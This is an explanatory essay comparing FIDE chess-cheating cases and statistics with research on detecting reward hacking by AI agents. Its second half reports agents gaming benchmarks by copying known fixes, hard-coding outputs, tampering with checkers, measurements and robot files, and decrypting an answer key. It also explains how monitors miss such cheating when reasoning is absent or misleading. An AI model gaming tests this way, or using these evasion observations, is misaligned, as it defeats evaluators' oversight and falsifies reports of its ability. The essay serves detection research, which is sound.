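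The large difference between programs' scores in Tetimov's case is a concern. A score of 4.69 means odds of about one in 700,000, and 3.00 means about one in 740, so the choice of program changes the odds by a factor of nearly a thousand. The commission called the Stockfish result slightly anomalous and did not explain it. One possible reason is that strong programs often choose different moves, so a player who copies one will match some of the others less well. Regan's test measures how closely a player's moves match those of computers in general and does not try to identify the program the player used. Designating one official program at least prevents an accuser from running several and reporting the highest score.

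The assumed rating has only a modest effect on the scores. In an earlier report on the same six games, Regan had assumed a rating of 1900 for Ricciardi instead of 1950, and each of the three component scores was about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. At that rate, Ricciardi, who attributed his improvement to yoga and meditation, would have needed a true strength of about 2270, over 400 points above his official rating, for his combined score to fall to 2.75, the threshold in FIDE's guidelines at the time.

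### How much each case needed the statistics

The commission considered what it would have decided without Regan's evidence. It found Tetimov's posture and his refusal suspicious, but not enough to show that cheating was the only reasonable explanation. FIDE records that the commission might have had to give him the benefit of the doubt and acquit him. The statistics were therefore decisive, even though they formally only supported the other evidence.

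The evidence against Ricciardi was stronger. He had hidden a wired box under his shirt, offered no explanation for it and prevented anyone from examining it. The commission thought this was probably enough to convict him by itself, although nobody had proved that the box could communicate. The commission banned both players for two years.

A hypothetical example shows why the same z-score can be much stronger evidence when the player also behaved suspiciously. Suppose one in 10,000 performances at in-person tournaments involves cheating, and half of the cheaters have z-scores as high as Tetimov's. In 300,000 performances, there would be 15 such cheaters and one honest player with a similar score. About one in 16 players identified by score alone would be honest, which is too many for the confidence of at least 99% that Regan associates with comfortable satisfaction.

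Suppose that one in five players who behave as Tetimov did is cheating. That is far from enough to convict anyone, but if a player from this group also has Tetimov's official score, the chance that the player is honest falls below one in 30,000. With the Stockfish score of 3.00 instead, that chance would still be only about 1%, if half of the cheats scored that high. When there is good evidence of conduct, the exact z-score and the disagreements between programs matter much less.

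This calculation treats the conduct and the moves as independent evidence, but they are only partly independent. The arbiter watched Ricciardi because of his results, and Tetimov was playing on the top board because he was winning. Anyone watched that closely may start to look odd, and a heavy shirt or a rigid posture would probably have gone unnoticed in a player who was losing. Close observation cannot, however, explain a wired box sewn into an undershirt.

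The commission held that a performance above a player's rating is, on its own, "no evidence whatsoever" and cannot justify even a reasonable suspicion. Tetimov's 8 points from 9 games mattered only in combination with his behaviour and an analysis of his moves.

### Who has to prove what

The commission explained the standard of comfortable satisfaction in terms of the conclusions a tribunal may draw from indirect evidence. In a criminal case, guilt must be the only reasonable conclusion, while in a civil case it need only be the most reasonable of several. Sports law requires clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the two that moves closer to the criminal one as the charge becomes more serious. The commission regarded computer cheating as a kind of fraud and recommended suspensions of up to three years for a first offence and up to 15 for a repeat.

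FIDE bears the burden of proof at the start. Once it presents enough evidence to justify a conviction if unanswered, the accused must rebut that evidence and will normally lose by offering nothing. The commission stated that the presumption of innocence from criminal law does not apply to sports discipline. The quality of the initial evidence is therefore very important, because a weak statistic could force an honest player to prove that they did not cheat.

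The commission wanted a check on Regan, who had served on FIDE's anti-cheating committee and written the initial reports on both players. It called Mark Watkins, a mathematician at the University of Sydney with no previous formal role at FIDE. Watkins supported Regan's approach but warned against treating a z-score as a decisive test of guilt or innocence. In his view, the raw probability matters most when the accused has no credible alternative explanation for it.

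Watkins compared the test to the athlete biological passport, which tracks an athlete's blood values over time to reveal doping. The Court of Arbitration for Sport has held that an athlete must explain an abnormal passport, but that the abnormality does not in itself establish a doping violation. Watkins thought a chess player's most serious defence would be a rival analysis that reached a different conclusion, since the commission would then have to decide whether it was credible enough to cast doubt on Regan's.

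Neither player attended the hearing in Madrid, where the commission heard both experts. Tetimov had sent only a short email about the facts, and Ricciardi's lawyers objected to statistical evidence in general but offered no calculations of their own. Watkins's support is valuable, but these cases did not test the model against a determined opponent with their own expert.

The cases also did not settle whether a z-score alone was enough to convict a player. FIDE's anti-cheating committee thought at the time that the system was not ready for that, and Regan wanted a score above 5 before relying on it alone. The commission noted that someone could argue for 4.75 or 4.5, but it had other evidence against both players, so it did not need to decide.

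The burden of proof is harder to shift to an AI agent. A chess player can describe how they prepared and produce their notes, but AISI found that models do not reliably admit to cheating when asked, so an agent's own account of a surprising score is weak evidence. Its developer can provide better evidence by rerunning the agent on fresh tasks with the suspected shortcut blocked.

### Cases in which the statistics decided nothing

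Igors Rausis was a 58-year-old grandmaster whose rating had climbed to almost 2700 in a few years, an extraordinary rise at that age. At a tournament in Strasbourg in July 2019, someone found a phone in a toilet he had just used. According to the Chess.com report *GM Igors Rausis Under Cheating Investigation*, he signed a statement that the phone was his and confirmed that he had used it during a game. FIDE later banned him for six years and revoked his title for several violations, all of which he had confessed to.

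Regan's work may have contributed to the confession. TIME reports that Rausis admitted to cheating once confronted with Regan's data. If so, the statistics helped produce better evidence, and the confession meant the commission did not have to decide how much weight to give the z-scores.

The dispute between Magnus Carlsen and Hans Niemann is a harder example because Niemann confessed to cheating, but in different games. Carlsen, then the world champion, lost to Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in September 2022 and withdrew from the tournament. Niemann admitted he had used computer help in online games when he was younger, but denied ever doing so in person. Carlsen then said he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted.

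Chess.com, where Niemann had played the online games, concluded in a 2022 report that he had likely cheated in more than 100 of them. Regan analyzed the games separately for FIDE's investigation and put the number at 32 to 55. Both analyses found more cheating than Niemann had admitted, and some of the games took place after he had turned 17, although he had spoken of cheating at 12 and 16. But Chess.com's count is two or three times Regan's, which is a large difference for two expert analyses of the same player.

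The result was different for games played in person. TarjeiJS, in *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling*, reports that Regan examined the Sinquefield Cup and 13 other tournaments from the previous three years and found no statistical evidence of cheating. FIDE also consulted two anonymous elite grandmasters. Both thought the games were normal for a grandmaster, though one found some "somewhat suspect". The organisers had noticed nothing suspicious in Niemann's behaviour.

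Carlsen objected that a single move can decide a game between top players and that Regan's method cannot detect help on so few moves. Regan roughly estimated that the method would have a fair chance of catching a cheat only if they had help on three moves per game over six to nine rounds, so a normal z-score cannot rule out occasional help. Schulz (2023), in *FIDE Ethics Commission fines Carlsen 10,000 euros*, reports that the commission accepted Carlsen's point, but the passage that TarjeiJS quotes from the decision presents it only as Carlsen's argument.

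The commission needed positive evidence to treat Niemann as a cheat in those games, and it had none. It called the case an "in-between situation", in which someone can have good grounds for suspicion even though the suspect is not found guilty. According to FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case*, Carlsen's suspicion was reasonable because of Niemann's confession and the Chess.com report. The commission therefore acquitted Carlsen of reckless accusation, but fined him €10,000 for leaving the tournament without a valid reason.

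Kirill Shevchenko's case is the clearest evidence that someone can use a phone during a game without producing an unusual statistic. He was a top-100 grandmaster when he played in the Spanish Team Championship in October 2024. ChessBase's *Ethics Commission sanctions Kirill Shevchenko with a ban of three years* (2025) reports that he repeatedly left the board and moved quickly when he returned. Two opponents complained. Investigators established that he always used the same toilet cubicle, and staff found a phone in the toilets with a handwritten note asking people not to touch it. A handwriting analysis linked the note to Shevchenko.

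Shevchenko first denied everything, then confessed that he had gone to the toilet several times during a game and used the phone to open Lichess, a chess site and app. Regan found no significant deviation from Shevchenko's usual level of play. This is not surprising, because the organisers expelled him after two rounds, which left few moves to analyse, and he said he had stopped leaving the table around move 30. A grandmaster also finds many of the best moves without help.

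The two panels that heard the case drew different conclusions from the same facts. In March 2025 the first found that Shevchenko had attempted to cheat but was not comfortably satisfied that he had cheated. According to FIDE, the panel banned him for three years, with one year suspended, and let him keep his title. The Fair Play Commission appealed. In August 2025 the appeal panel held that his confession was sufficient proof of cheating, and that under FIDE's code an attempt is just as serious as cheating. It left the ban in place and revoked the title, according to FIDE's *Case no. 06/2024*.

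Shevchenko's side had pointed to the lack of statistical evidence. The Fair Play Commission replied that if it looked only at his game against Francisco Vallejo, three of eight tests would reach FIDE's current threshold of 2.50 for supporting evidence. It declined to use those results because nobody may select one game and ignore the tests that came out differently. It also said that the normal overall result did not exonerate him. Both points seem right, and the commission deserves credit for applying the first against its own interest.

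### The ruling against Kramnik

In 2006, Topalov's camp accused Kramnik of cheating, using a crude count of his moves that matched a chess engine's. Kramnik later became the most prominent accuser in chess. From September 2023 he published statistics about named players' online games, often with remarks such as an invitation to readers to draw their own conclusions. He called Chess.com's Titled Tuesday events "Cheating Tuesdays". In July 2026 FIDE's disciplinary chamber found him guilty on eight of eleven charges.

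The findings that Kramnik had engaged in cyberbullying and failed in his responsibilities as a role model were unanimous. The rest were by majority, including psychological abuse, refusing to cooperate with the investigation, and making reckless or manifestly unfounded accusations of cheating. Kramnik denied that he had accused anyone. He also argued that FIDE and Chess.com had ignored his offers to cooperate and that he was the target of insults.

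According to FIDE, the majority considered an accusation unjustified if it lacks objectively reasonable and verifiable grounds, even if it later turns out to be true, so its reasoning did not depend on whether any of the named players had cheated. Someone can also make an accusation without using the word "cheat", by repeatedly publishing a player's name beside suspicious figures and inviting readers to infer cheating.

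The majority also held that general concern about online cheating does not justify suspicion of a particular person. Even if Kramnik's analysis had warranted a private inquiry, it did not warrant publication, because FIDE has confidential procedures for reporting suspicions. The whole chamber observed that Regan, the playing platforms and others who run the established detection systems do not publish results about named individuals. It also noted that a search for unusually successful streaks will inevitably single out people who play very long online sessions.

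The chamber's chairman, Khaled Arfa, dissented on the accusation charges. He argued that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation, and that complaints by other leading players about online cheating gave Kramnik acceptable grounds for suspicion. He also thought Kramnik should not be faulted for using an unverified method when FIDE's own experts had lacked the information to refute it. That last argument seems weak, since the experts lacked the information largely because Kramnik had not disclosed his method and had refused to answer the investigators' questions.

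Arfa compared Kramnik's case to Carlsen's. FIDE charged both men under the same rule against reckless accusations. Carlsen had been much more explicit, but he could point to Niemann's confession and a detailed report by the platform, while Kramnik had his own figures and other people's general complaints. The different outcomes fit the view that a statistic needs other evidence to support it, and they extend that view from convicting a player to accusing one in public.

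The evidence of harm was serious. David Navara, a Czech grandmaster, told FIDE that the accusations had caused him sleeping problems, panic attacks and, in June 2024, suicidal thoughts. Friends of the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky described him as deeply distressed and preoccupied with proving his innocence. Regan had found no evidence of cheating in Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games. Naroditsky died before FIDE opened the case. The Fair Play Commission mentioned his death as context but did not suggest that the accusations had caused it, and the chamber made no such finding. Kramnik denied accusing Navara of cheating and denied responsibility for harm to either man.

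The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a fine of €25,000. The chamber held that the code does not allow both penalties for the same offence, and took into account that Kramnik was a first-time offender. It banned him from FIDE competitions and most official roles in chess for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do twelve months of unpaid service to the chess community. World Chess' *FIDE Suspends Kramnik Over Public Cheating Accusations* quotes him as responding, "This isn't over". He had 21 days to appeal.

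### Whether such caution lets cheats go free

Critics of this caution argue that it protects the most careful cheats. In ChessBase's *Carlsen’s public statement*, Carlsen calls cheating an existential threat to chess and urges organisers to consider stronger security and better detection methods. Someone who hides a device well and uses it for one or two decisive moves will leave neither physical evidence nor a high z-score. If nobody had found Shevchenko's phone, FIDE would have had no case against him based on his moves.

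The critics are right that some cheats must be escaping, and nobody can say how many, but that alone doesn't justify convicting on weaker statistics. A lower threshold would put more innocent players under suspicion, and it would do little to catch a player who takes help on one move per game, because the rest of the moves look honest. The strict view does have a real drawback. If no one saw anything, a player would go free even when the moves were almost impossible to explain as honest. FIDE decided to accept some risk of error when it created a presumption for scores above 5.00.

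Moderately suspicious statistics are better used to decide whom to watch. FIDE's screening tool runs during tournaments, so arbiters can discreetly observe players with unusual scores and search them if there is reason to. Refusing a search can itself be an offence. In a 2023 case, FIDE banned a player for a year for refusing a scan, without having to prove that he had cheated.

Statistics can support other evidence only if that evidence can still be found. An arbiter who receives a high z-score a week after the tournament can no longer check a player for a hidden earpiece, and in online chess there may be no arbiter in the room. An evaluator of AI agents is in a better position if the action record is complete, because they can still examine every command the agent ran, even weeks after a suspicious score.

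## The view that an agent's actions give it away

An agent normally has to run a command to open an answer file or alter a checking script, and that command stays in the action record. On this view, evaluators should worry less about whether a score is surprising and more about how the agent got it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which introduces HackBench, a test for cheating detectors, defines reward hacking by how the agent obtained the reward. Under that definition, nobody can identify cheating from the reward alone.

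An agent's actions sometimes show unmistakably that it cheated. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to add a feature to OpenLibrary, an open-source book catalogue. The agent downloaded the project's public repository, searched its history for the change that had added the feature, and copied the finished files. An evaluator can catch some cheating with a simple rule. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checks whether an agent has edited the test files, and also uses hidden tests and a language model that judges the run.

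Other cheating consists mainly of work that the agent did not do. For example, an agent can write a program that only hard-codes the right outputs for the tested inputs, using the same kinds of commands it would use to write any other program. Someone has to judge whether the agent's actions completed the task, which is harder than noticing that it opened a forbidden file.

### Judging runs with and without the reasoning

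In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) assembled a collection of runs that can test this view. They started with 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks and told agents to look for ways to pass each automatic check without solving the task as intended. They confirmed that cheating worked on 331 of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 produced the collection's 3,632 cheating runs and its 2,352 honest runs, in which the agents were not told to cheat.

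In 2,243 of the cheating runs, the agent's solution passed the tests but had no meaningful logic. In 1,071 the agent made up the expected output, in 529 it read the checker's source code or an answer key, and in 428 it replaced or modified system programs or libraries. Some runs belong to several of these groups.

GPT-5.4 then acted as a judge and gave each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. It scored three versions of every cheating run:

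| Version of the cheating runs | AUC | Detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and full reasoning | 0.97 | 82% |
| Actions and reasoning, reworded to remove explicit mentions of cheating | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions and their outputs only | 0.92 | 44% |

The AUC may not show how much the reasoning matters in practice, because it gives equal weight to every false-positive rate, including rates of 40% or 60%, which few evaluators would accept. By this measure, removing the reasoning has little effect. The chance that a random honest run looks more suspicious than a random cheating run rises only from about 3% to 8%.

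The detection rate at a strict threshold is closer to what an evaluator would experience. Removing the reasoning increases the number of missed cheating runs from about 640 to about 2,030. The average cheating run still looks suspicious, with a score of 0.82 instead of 0.96. But many cheating runs no longer stand out from the most suspicious-looking honest runs, which was also the weakness of counting heads in the coin example.

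The fall from 82% to 44% probably overstates how much the reasoning helps the judge, because the full version of each cheating run also contains the instruction to cheat. The middle row may be a fairer starting point. The honest runs have exactly the same average score in all three comparisons, which suggests that the judge always read them with their reasoning. If so, the 44% comes from comparing cheating runs without their reasoning to honest runs with theirs. Removing the reasoning from both could raise or lower the figure.

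The results also vary by agent. From actions alone, the judge's AUC was 0.95 for GPT-5.4's cheating runs and 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The share of cheating that actions reveal also depends on the judge and the threshold. In *A False Average*, Shiromani and Richter (2026) put it at about 77% for Terminal Wrench. Results can be much worse on other data. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model that read only the run records was right 36% of the time.

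### Which actions carry the signal

Scoring runs with a frontier model is expensive, and it is hard to know what the scores depend on. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a much smaller detector on the Terminal Wrench runs. It is an encoder, a neural network that turns the text of a run into 128 numbers, the coordinates of a point on a sphere. It has about 14 million parameters and took 15 hours to train on a laptop. The researchers estimate that scoring a run with it costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much as with GPT-5.4.

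Each run has three yes-or-no labels: whether it passed the check, whether the agent cheated, and whether the agent had an instruction to cheat. Training adjusts the encoder so that the distance between any two runs reflects how many labels they differ on:

target distance = 2 × (number of labels that differ) ÷ 3

Two runs with identical labels should land on the same point. A successful cheating run and an ordinary honest run differ on two labels, so they should be 4/3 apart on a sphere where opposite points are 2 apart. After training, a simple formula called a logistic regression converts each run's position into a probability of cheating. Belenky and colleagues tested the detector on 690 runs of tasks not used in training.

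With the reasoning included, the detector had an AUC of 0.95 and caught 83% of cheating runs at a 5% false-positive rate. Removing the reasoning from the test runs lowered the AUC to 0.62 and the detection rate to 9%. This drop reflects how much the encoder relied on reasoning, so it doesn't show how much information the actions contain. A second encoder, trained from scratch on actions alone to test this, reached an AUC of 0.76 and caught 23% of cheating runs.

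The actions carry a signal, but a small network extracts only some of it. GPT-5.4 caught 44% of cheats from the same kind of record, but its test was easier because the honest runs in the encoder's test set include agents that were told to cheat and didn't, which are harder to tell apart from cheats. Nobody has yet tested whether a larger network trained on actions would close the gap.

To find out which actions mattered, Belenky and colleagues deleted them one at a time and measured how the score changed. The first fifth of a cheating run accounted for about 54% of the total effect on the encoder that used reasoning. Agents typically inspected the checker first and then built a way around it.

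The encoder trained on actions responded to similar behaviour. The runs it caught contained commands that looked for files with "check" or "verify" in their names, displayed the contents of a sanity-check folder, or searched a program for the word "secret". In the runs it missed, the agent mostly listed files, displayed them and searched their text, which honest agents do all the time.

Much of the signal therefore comes from actions that could be preparation for cheating but can also be innocent. A good engineer often reads the tests to learn what a program must do. Inspecting the checker gives an agent an opportunity to cheat, as leaving the board does for a chess player, so it is a reason to examine the rest of the run.

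An evaluator who already has the reasoning would gain little from adding the actions-only encoder. In a sample with 167 cheating runs, the encoder given the reasoning caught 143. The actions-only encoder caught 7 that the first had missed and wrongly flagged 43 honest runs that the first had cleared.

### What an instruction to cheat does to the evidence

Every cheating run in Terminal Wrench comes from an agent that had been told to cheat. Belenky and colleagues found that a crude classifier could identify the original cheating runs with an AUC of about 0.97 from the words in the first two steps alone, because those steps contained the instruction. Even after the rewording, 1,246 of the 3,632 runs still contained references to the instruction, such as descriptions of the agent as an authorised red-team tester. The researchers removed those runs before training.

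Some agents ignored the instruction to cheat, and either solved the task properly or failed. When GPT-5.4 judged these runs with access to their reasoning, it gave them a median suspicion score of 0.94, compared with 0.05 for honest runs without the instruction. Belenky and colleagues consider the high score reasonable because the reasoning does discuss cheating. But a judge that reads the reasoning may partly be detecting the instruction rather than the cheating, which would make the reasoning look more useful than it would be against an agent that cheats without being told to.

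The instruction probably affects the actions as well. An agent told to defeat a checker has a reason to look for the checker first. Without that instruction, an agent might work honestly for an hour, get stuck and take a shortcut it happens to find. Its record would contain more ordinary work and perhaps no early inspection of the checker. The detection rates from Terminal Wrench may therefore overstate how detectable spontaneous cheating is.

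Unprompted cheating can still be blatant. Cursor's AI auditor examined the records of ordinary benchmark runs and caught Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieving known fixes in most of the model's successful runs. Jain writes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that agents can find such fixes in a project's history or on the public web, and either search normally leaves a command in the record. The audit shows that actions reveal much unprompted cheating, but not how much the auditor missed.

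### Measuring how much reasoning an answer needed

Some cheating involves no suspicious command. For example, if a maths problem accidentally contains its own answer, a model can use that answer and write out a plausible derivation. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, instead check whether a model can give a rewarded answer long before its written reasoning is finished. A cheating model should be able to do this, because cheating is usually easier than solving the problem.

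The length of a model's reasoning does not reveal whether it cheated, because a model can write a long justification for an answer it already has. In these experiments, length changed in much the same way in cheating and honest models. The researchers instead propose TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

TRACE cuts off a completed chain of thought partway through, for example after the first quarter, and adds a marker that ends the reasoning, so the model has to answer immediately. For maths problems, Wang and colleagues sample five answers at each cut-off and average their rewards. For coding problems, they take one answer and use the share of tests it passes. They repeat this at successive cut-offs and plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept. The TRACE score is the area under this curve,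 which is not the same as a detector's AUC.

Suppose two responses both end in a rewarded answer, and the evaluator tries five cut-offs:

| Share of reasoning kept | Average reward, honest response | Average reward, cheating response |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If we join the points with straight lines, the area under them is 0.25 times the sum of the three middle values and half of each end value. The honest response scores 0.25 × (0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.275, and the cheating response scores 0.25 × (0.3 + 0.8 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.90. The threshold is the model's average score before the training in which it might learn to cheat. If the threshold were 0.35, TRACE would flag only the cheating response.

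Wang and colleagues tested the method by training small open models on problems with deliberate loopholes. In one maths version, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. One coding version included a solution that the model was told not to use, and the other accepted any program containing the word "else". They identified which responses relied on a hint by replacing the hint with a wrong one and checking whether the model then failed.

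The researchers compared TRACE with monitors, which are language models that read the chain of thought and look for cheating. They scored each method by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged responses that are cheating, and has a maximum of 1. TRACE scored over 65% higher than a 72-billion-parameter monitor in maths, and over 30% higher than a 32-billion-parameter monitor in coding. In a test with a single model on problems with and without a hint, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in maths and about 0.6 in coding, while the monitor scored about 0.7 and below 0.1.

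The negative-number loophole shows why the monitors struggled. Some models wrote a normal derivation and put a minus sign in front of the final answer. When TRACE cut the reasoning short, the same models gave negative answers from the start.

TRACE can also help find an unknown loophole. Wang and colleagues divided responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the problems in each. The model identified the disguised problem number, but failed to do so when the groups came from the reasoning monitor instead.

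To use TRACE, an evaluator needs the raw text of the model's reasoning and the ability to restart the model from a shortened copy of it. A customer who sees only a summary therefore cannot run the test. The evaluator does not have to understand or believe the reasoning, so a misleading explanation does not defeat the test in the way it can defeat a monitor that reads the reasoning.

The method depends on the reasoning contributing to the answer. On multiple-choice questions, a model may guess correctly at once. A model that overthinks easy problems can also get a high score without cheating. If the model already cheated before the training, the threshold will be too high. One small model wrote no reasoning, so there was nothing to cut.

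The loopholes were artificial, and each problem needed only one answer. To apply TRACE to an agent that runs hundreds of commands, an evaluator would probably have to restore the computer to its earlier state at every cut-off. The assumption that cheating is easy can also fail, as when OpenAI's agents spent exceptional effort getting the ExploitGym solutions. Reasoning monitors may do better when cheating takes effort. When Wang and colleagues disguised the hint so that using it required several calculations, the model had to write out the calculations, and the 72-billion-parameter monitor could catch the cheating.

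### Whether detectors work on other data

Most detectors are tested on the kind of data they were designed for. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) converted eleven public datasets to a common format to see whether good results carry over to other kinds of data. Their main tests cover six of the eleven. They added Terminal Wrench to the collection after the experiments.

Six language models with no special training judged up to 5,021 examples. The best had an AUC of 0.96, and two classified more than 93% of the examples correctly. But at the same threshold, one model flagged about 2% of honest examples and another flagged 35%.

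The results were worse for long runs with tools, which most resemble the work of AI agents. Two of the datasets, METR's MALT and Patronus TRACE (unrelated to the TRACE method), consist of such runs. On these two, four of the strongest models were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate than on the other four datasets, and their detection rates were 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets also differ in length, subject and labelling, so Quan and colleagues cannot tell which difference is responsible.

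Some of the best support for the view that actions reveal cheating comes from a test that removed the agents' reasoning from what three models saw. Removing it lowered one model's AUC from 0.98 to 0.95, left another's unchanged at 0.82, and raised the third's from 0.78 to 0.85. When the models saw only the reasoning, their AUCs were between 0.59 and 0.66, so the agents' actions and outputs were much more informative than their reasoning.

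This seems to conflict with Terminal Wrench, where removing the reasoning cut the detection rate almost in half. A small change in AUC can correspond to a large change in detection at a strict threshold, which may explain part of the difference. Many of the examples are also short tasks in which the answer itself reveals the cheating, such as a recommendation letter full of superlatives because the grader counts positive words. About 85% of the examples come from datasets whose creators prompted models to cheat.

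Quan and colleagues also trained a small model on five of the datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. Training raised the average AUC from 0.86 to 0.90, but it lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.73 on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of short tasks with easily gamed measures. When the training and test examples came from the same datasets, the AUC was 0.997. Evaluators should therefore give little weight to a near-perfect published score until the detector has also worked on runs from their own tasks.

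### What could stand in for an engine match

None of these detectors has a simple standard of comparison like the chess engine's first choice. The closest equivalent in many AI tasks is a reference solution, such as the fix that a program's developers made. An agent whose solution is almost identical may have found the reference or memorised it during training. If the agent memorised the reference, it runs no suspicious command, so the similarity may be the only evidence.

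*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this similarity on 300 tasks to repair security flaws in C and C++ programs. Its score runs from 0 to 1. Overlap between the two pieces of changed code makes up 60% of the score, and half of that gives extra weight to the programming language's keywords. The other 40% comes from the structure of the surrounding code and how data moves through it. The score ignores comments and treats all fixed text and numbers alike, so an agent cannot hide a copied repair by rewording an error message.

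Shen and colleagues treated any score above 0.75 as a sign of memorisation and found no false positives in a set they checked by hand. On average, 25% of the agents' repairs exceeded the threshold, compared with 11% when the same models saw only the relevant piece of code and had no tools. They suggest that seeing more of the program helps a model recall the historical repair.

Forced moves are a problem here too, because a competent programmer may write almost exactly what the developers wrote if the natural repair is a single check on the length of an input. The agents could also test their work, so some of the increase from 11% to 25% may come from better repairs. A manual check can confirm that two repairs match, but confirming that the model remembered the developers' repair is much harder. Regan's method would first predict how closely an honest solution to each task should match the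 developers' repair, and nobody seems to have done this for code.

The choice of measure also makes a large difference. *AgenticRepair* (2026) reports on a different agent that attempted the same 300 tasks. It scores similarity by dividing the number of changed lines that the agent's repair and the reference repair share by the number that appear in either. None of the agent's 298 repairs was identical to the reference, the average similarity was 0.12, and two scored 0.70 or more. The agents may have differed, but comparing whole lines would also miss the similarity when a repair makes the same check in the same place with a different error message, as in one of Shen and colleagues' examples.

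A match in an arbitrary detail is much better evidence. Endor Labs' *Recall not reasoning* describes an agent that found an installed copy of the corrected code and said the copy confirmed a solution it had worked out independently. The agent's code matched the copy character for character, including a comment with the number of the original bug report, and the earlier record contained no draft. A bug may have only one sensible fix, but an honest programmer would have no reason to write the same comment. The instructions to an AI reviewer in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) also list matching stray comments as a sign that the model had the solution in its training data.

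Evaluators can also look at the whole distribution of similarity scores. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compares every successful solution with its reference on the assumption that widespread copying would produce a cluster of scores near 1. This method requires no threshold for individual runs, but a few copied solutions would not produce a visible cluster.

Implausible speed can also reveal cheating, because hardware has physical limits. In *InferenceBench* (2026), where agents try to make a language model run faster, one agent's system recorded 118 million tokens per second on a single processor. The system had tampered with the measurement, and its output was just accurate enough to pass the quality check. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) automatically sets aside such outliers, including two programs with apparent speed-ups of 61,000 times. These programs were supposed to apply functions that leave positive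 numbers unchanged. Because every test input was positive, they could pass by simply returning the input.

These cases are easy because the result would be impossible for any honest agent, however capable. Most suspicious results are less extreme. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) has an AI auditor look for scores that seem too high for the complexity of the agent's code, but treats them as only a medium-severity sign of cheating, presumably because a short program can also score well honestly.

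Unusual token use is harder still to interpret. In two of the 1,266 tasks on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answer key. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026) reports that one of these runs used about 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median. That would have been a good reason to examine the run, but much of the unusual effort seems to have been honest work on a hard question. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that the model began with an exhaustive web search of around 30 million tokens.

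Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* reports that an improved detection process found 11 unintended solutions when several agents worked together on BrowseComp. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those tasks, the agents still got eight right, so the answers alone would have been little help in detecting the unintended solutions.

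## The view that the test must be built to expose cheating

Some researchers doubt that an agent's record is good enough evidence by itself. They would rather design the test so that cheating shows up in the result, or in a log that the agent does not control. *BenchShield* supports this view with a test of Claude Opus 5 as a cheating detector. The model received the task, the agent's record and the final result of each run, and classified the run as cheating or honest. It was right 36.4% of the time. By majority vote over three attempts per run, it missed 65% of the cheating runs and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones.

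The runs came from a collection of 456 that the researchers selected from more than 31,000 public runs on three agent benchmarks. They kept only runs with complete files, and three annotators reviewed each one independently before settling their disagreements. The test of Claude Opus 5 covered 26 tasks. The paper describes the sample as 40 cheating and honest runs. The error rates are consistent with 40 runs of each kind, with 26 cheating runs missed and 25 honest runs flagged, but not with 40 runs in total.

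The annotators had evidence the model did not have. They could see from the checker's source code which of an agent's attempts could affect the score, from the outcome records whether any did, and from the task's configuration what the agent could reach.

Missing evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because guessing would be right half the time. Either something in the records misled the model, or it used a different definition of cheating. The researchers mention that benchmarks disagree about failed attempts, minor breaches of the rules, and honest solutions that follow an abandoned attempt to cheat. The runs may also have been unusually hard to judge. The paper presents the result alongside an experiment on 60 tasks, chosen because it was impossible to tell from the task files alone whether an agent had cheated. It does not say whether the 26 tasks were among those 60.

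Judges did much better in studies with more obvious cheating, such as Terminal Wrench, where agents were told to cheat. On long software tasks, METR's GPT-5 judge missed 16.7% of cheats and flagged 4.6% of honest runs, according to Gabor and colleagues. The 36% is therefore probably near the bottom of the range, but it shows that a judge's accuracy on one set of tasks may not carry over to another.

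One of *BenchShield*'s cases shows how cheating can escape a search for forbidden actions. The task was to write a program that makes a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. The agent's program also opened the file describing the robot and cut the robot's masses to almost nothing, so that nearly any motion would pass. The file changed only later, when the checker ran the program. The agent's own commands looked like ordinary programming, and an AI auditor found the cheating only by reading the program and its edit history.

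The researchers' own system records which files changed, what reached the checker and where the score came from. It gave a verdict on 126 of 144 runs and was right on 121 of them, or 96%. If the 18 runs without a verdict count as failures, the figure is 84%. The comparison with 36% is also uneven, because 34 of the 144 runs just ran the task's reference solution. The system caught 50 of the 60 cheating runs and wrongly flagged 3 of the 50 honest runs in which a loophole was available.

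### Planted shortcuts

An evaluator can leave a shortcut in the test on purpose and log any use of it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this with 21 text games. The agent can play the game or browse a simulated file system, and a program checks every action for use of the planted shortcuts. In Wordle, for example, the agent has to guess a hidden word, and one of the files contains that word. If the agent opens the file, the program flags it.

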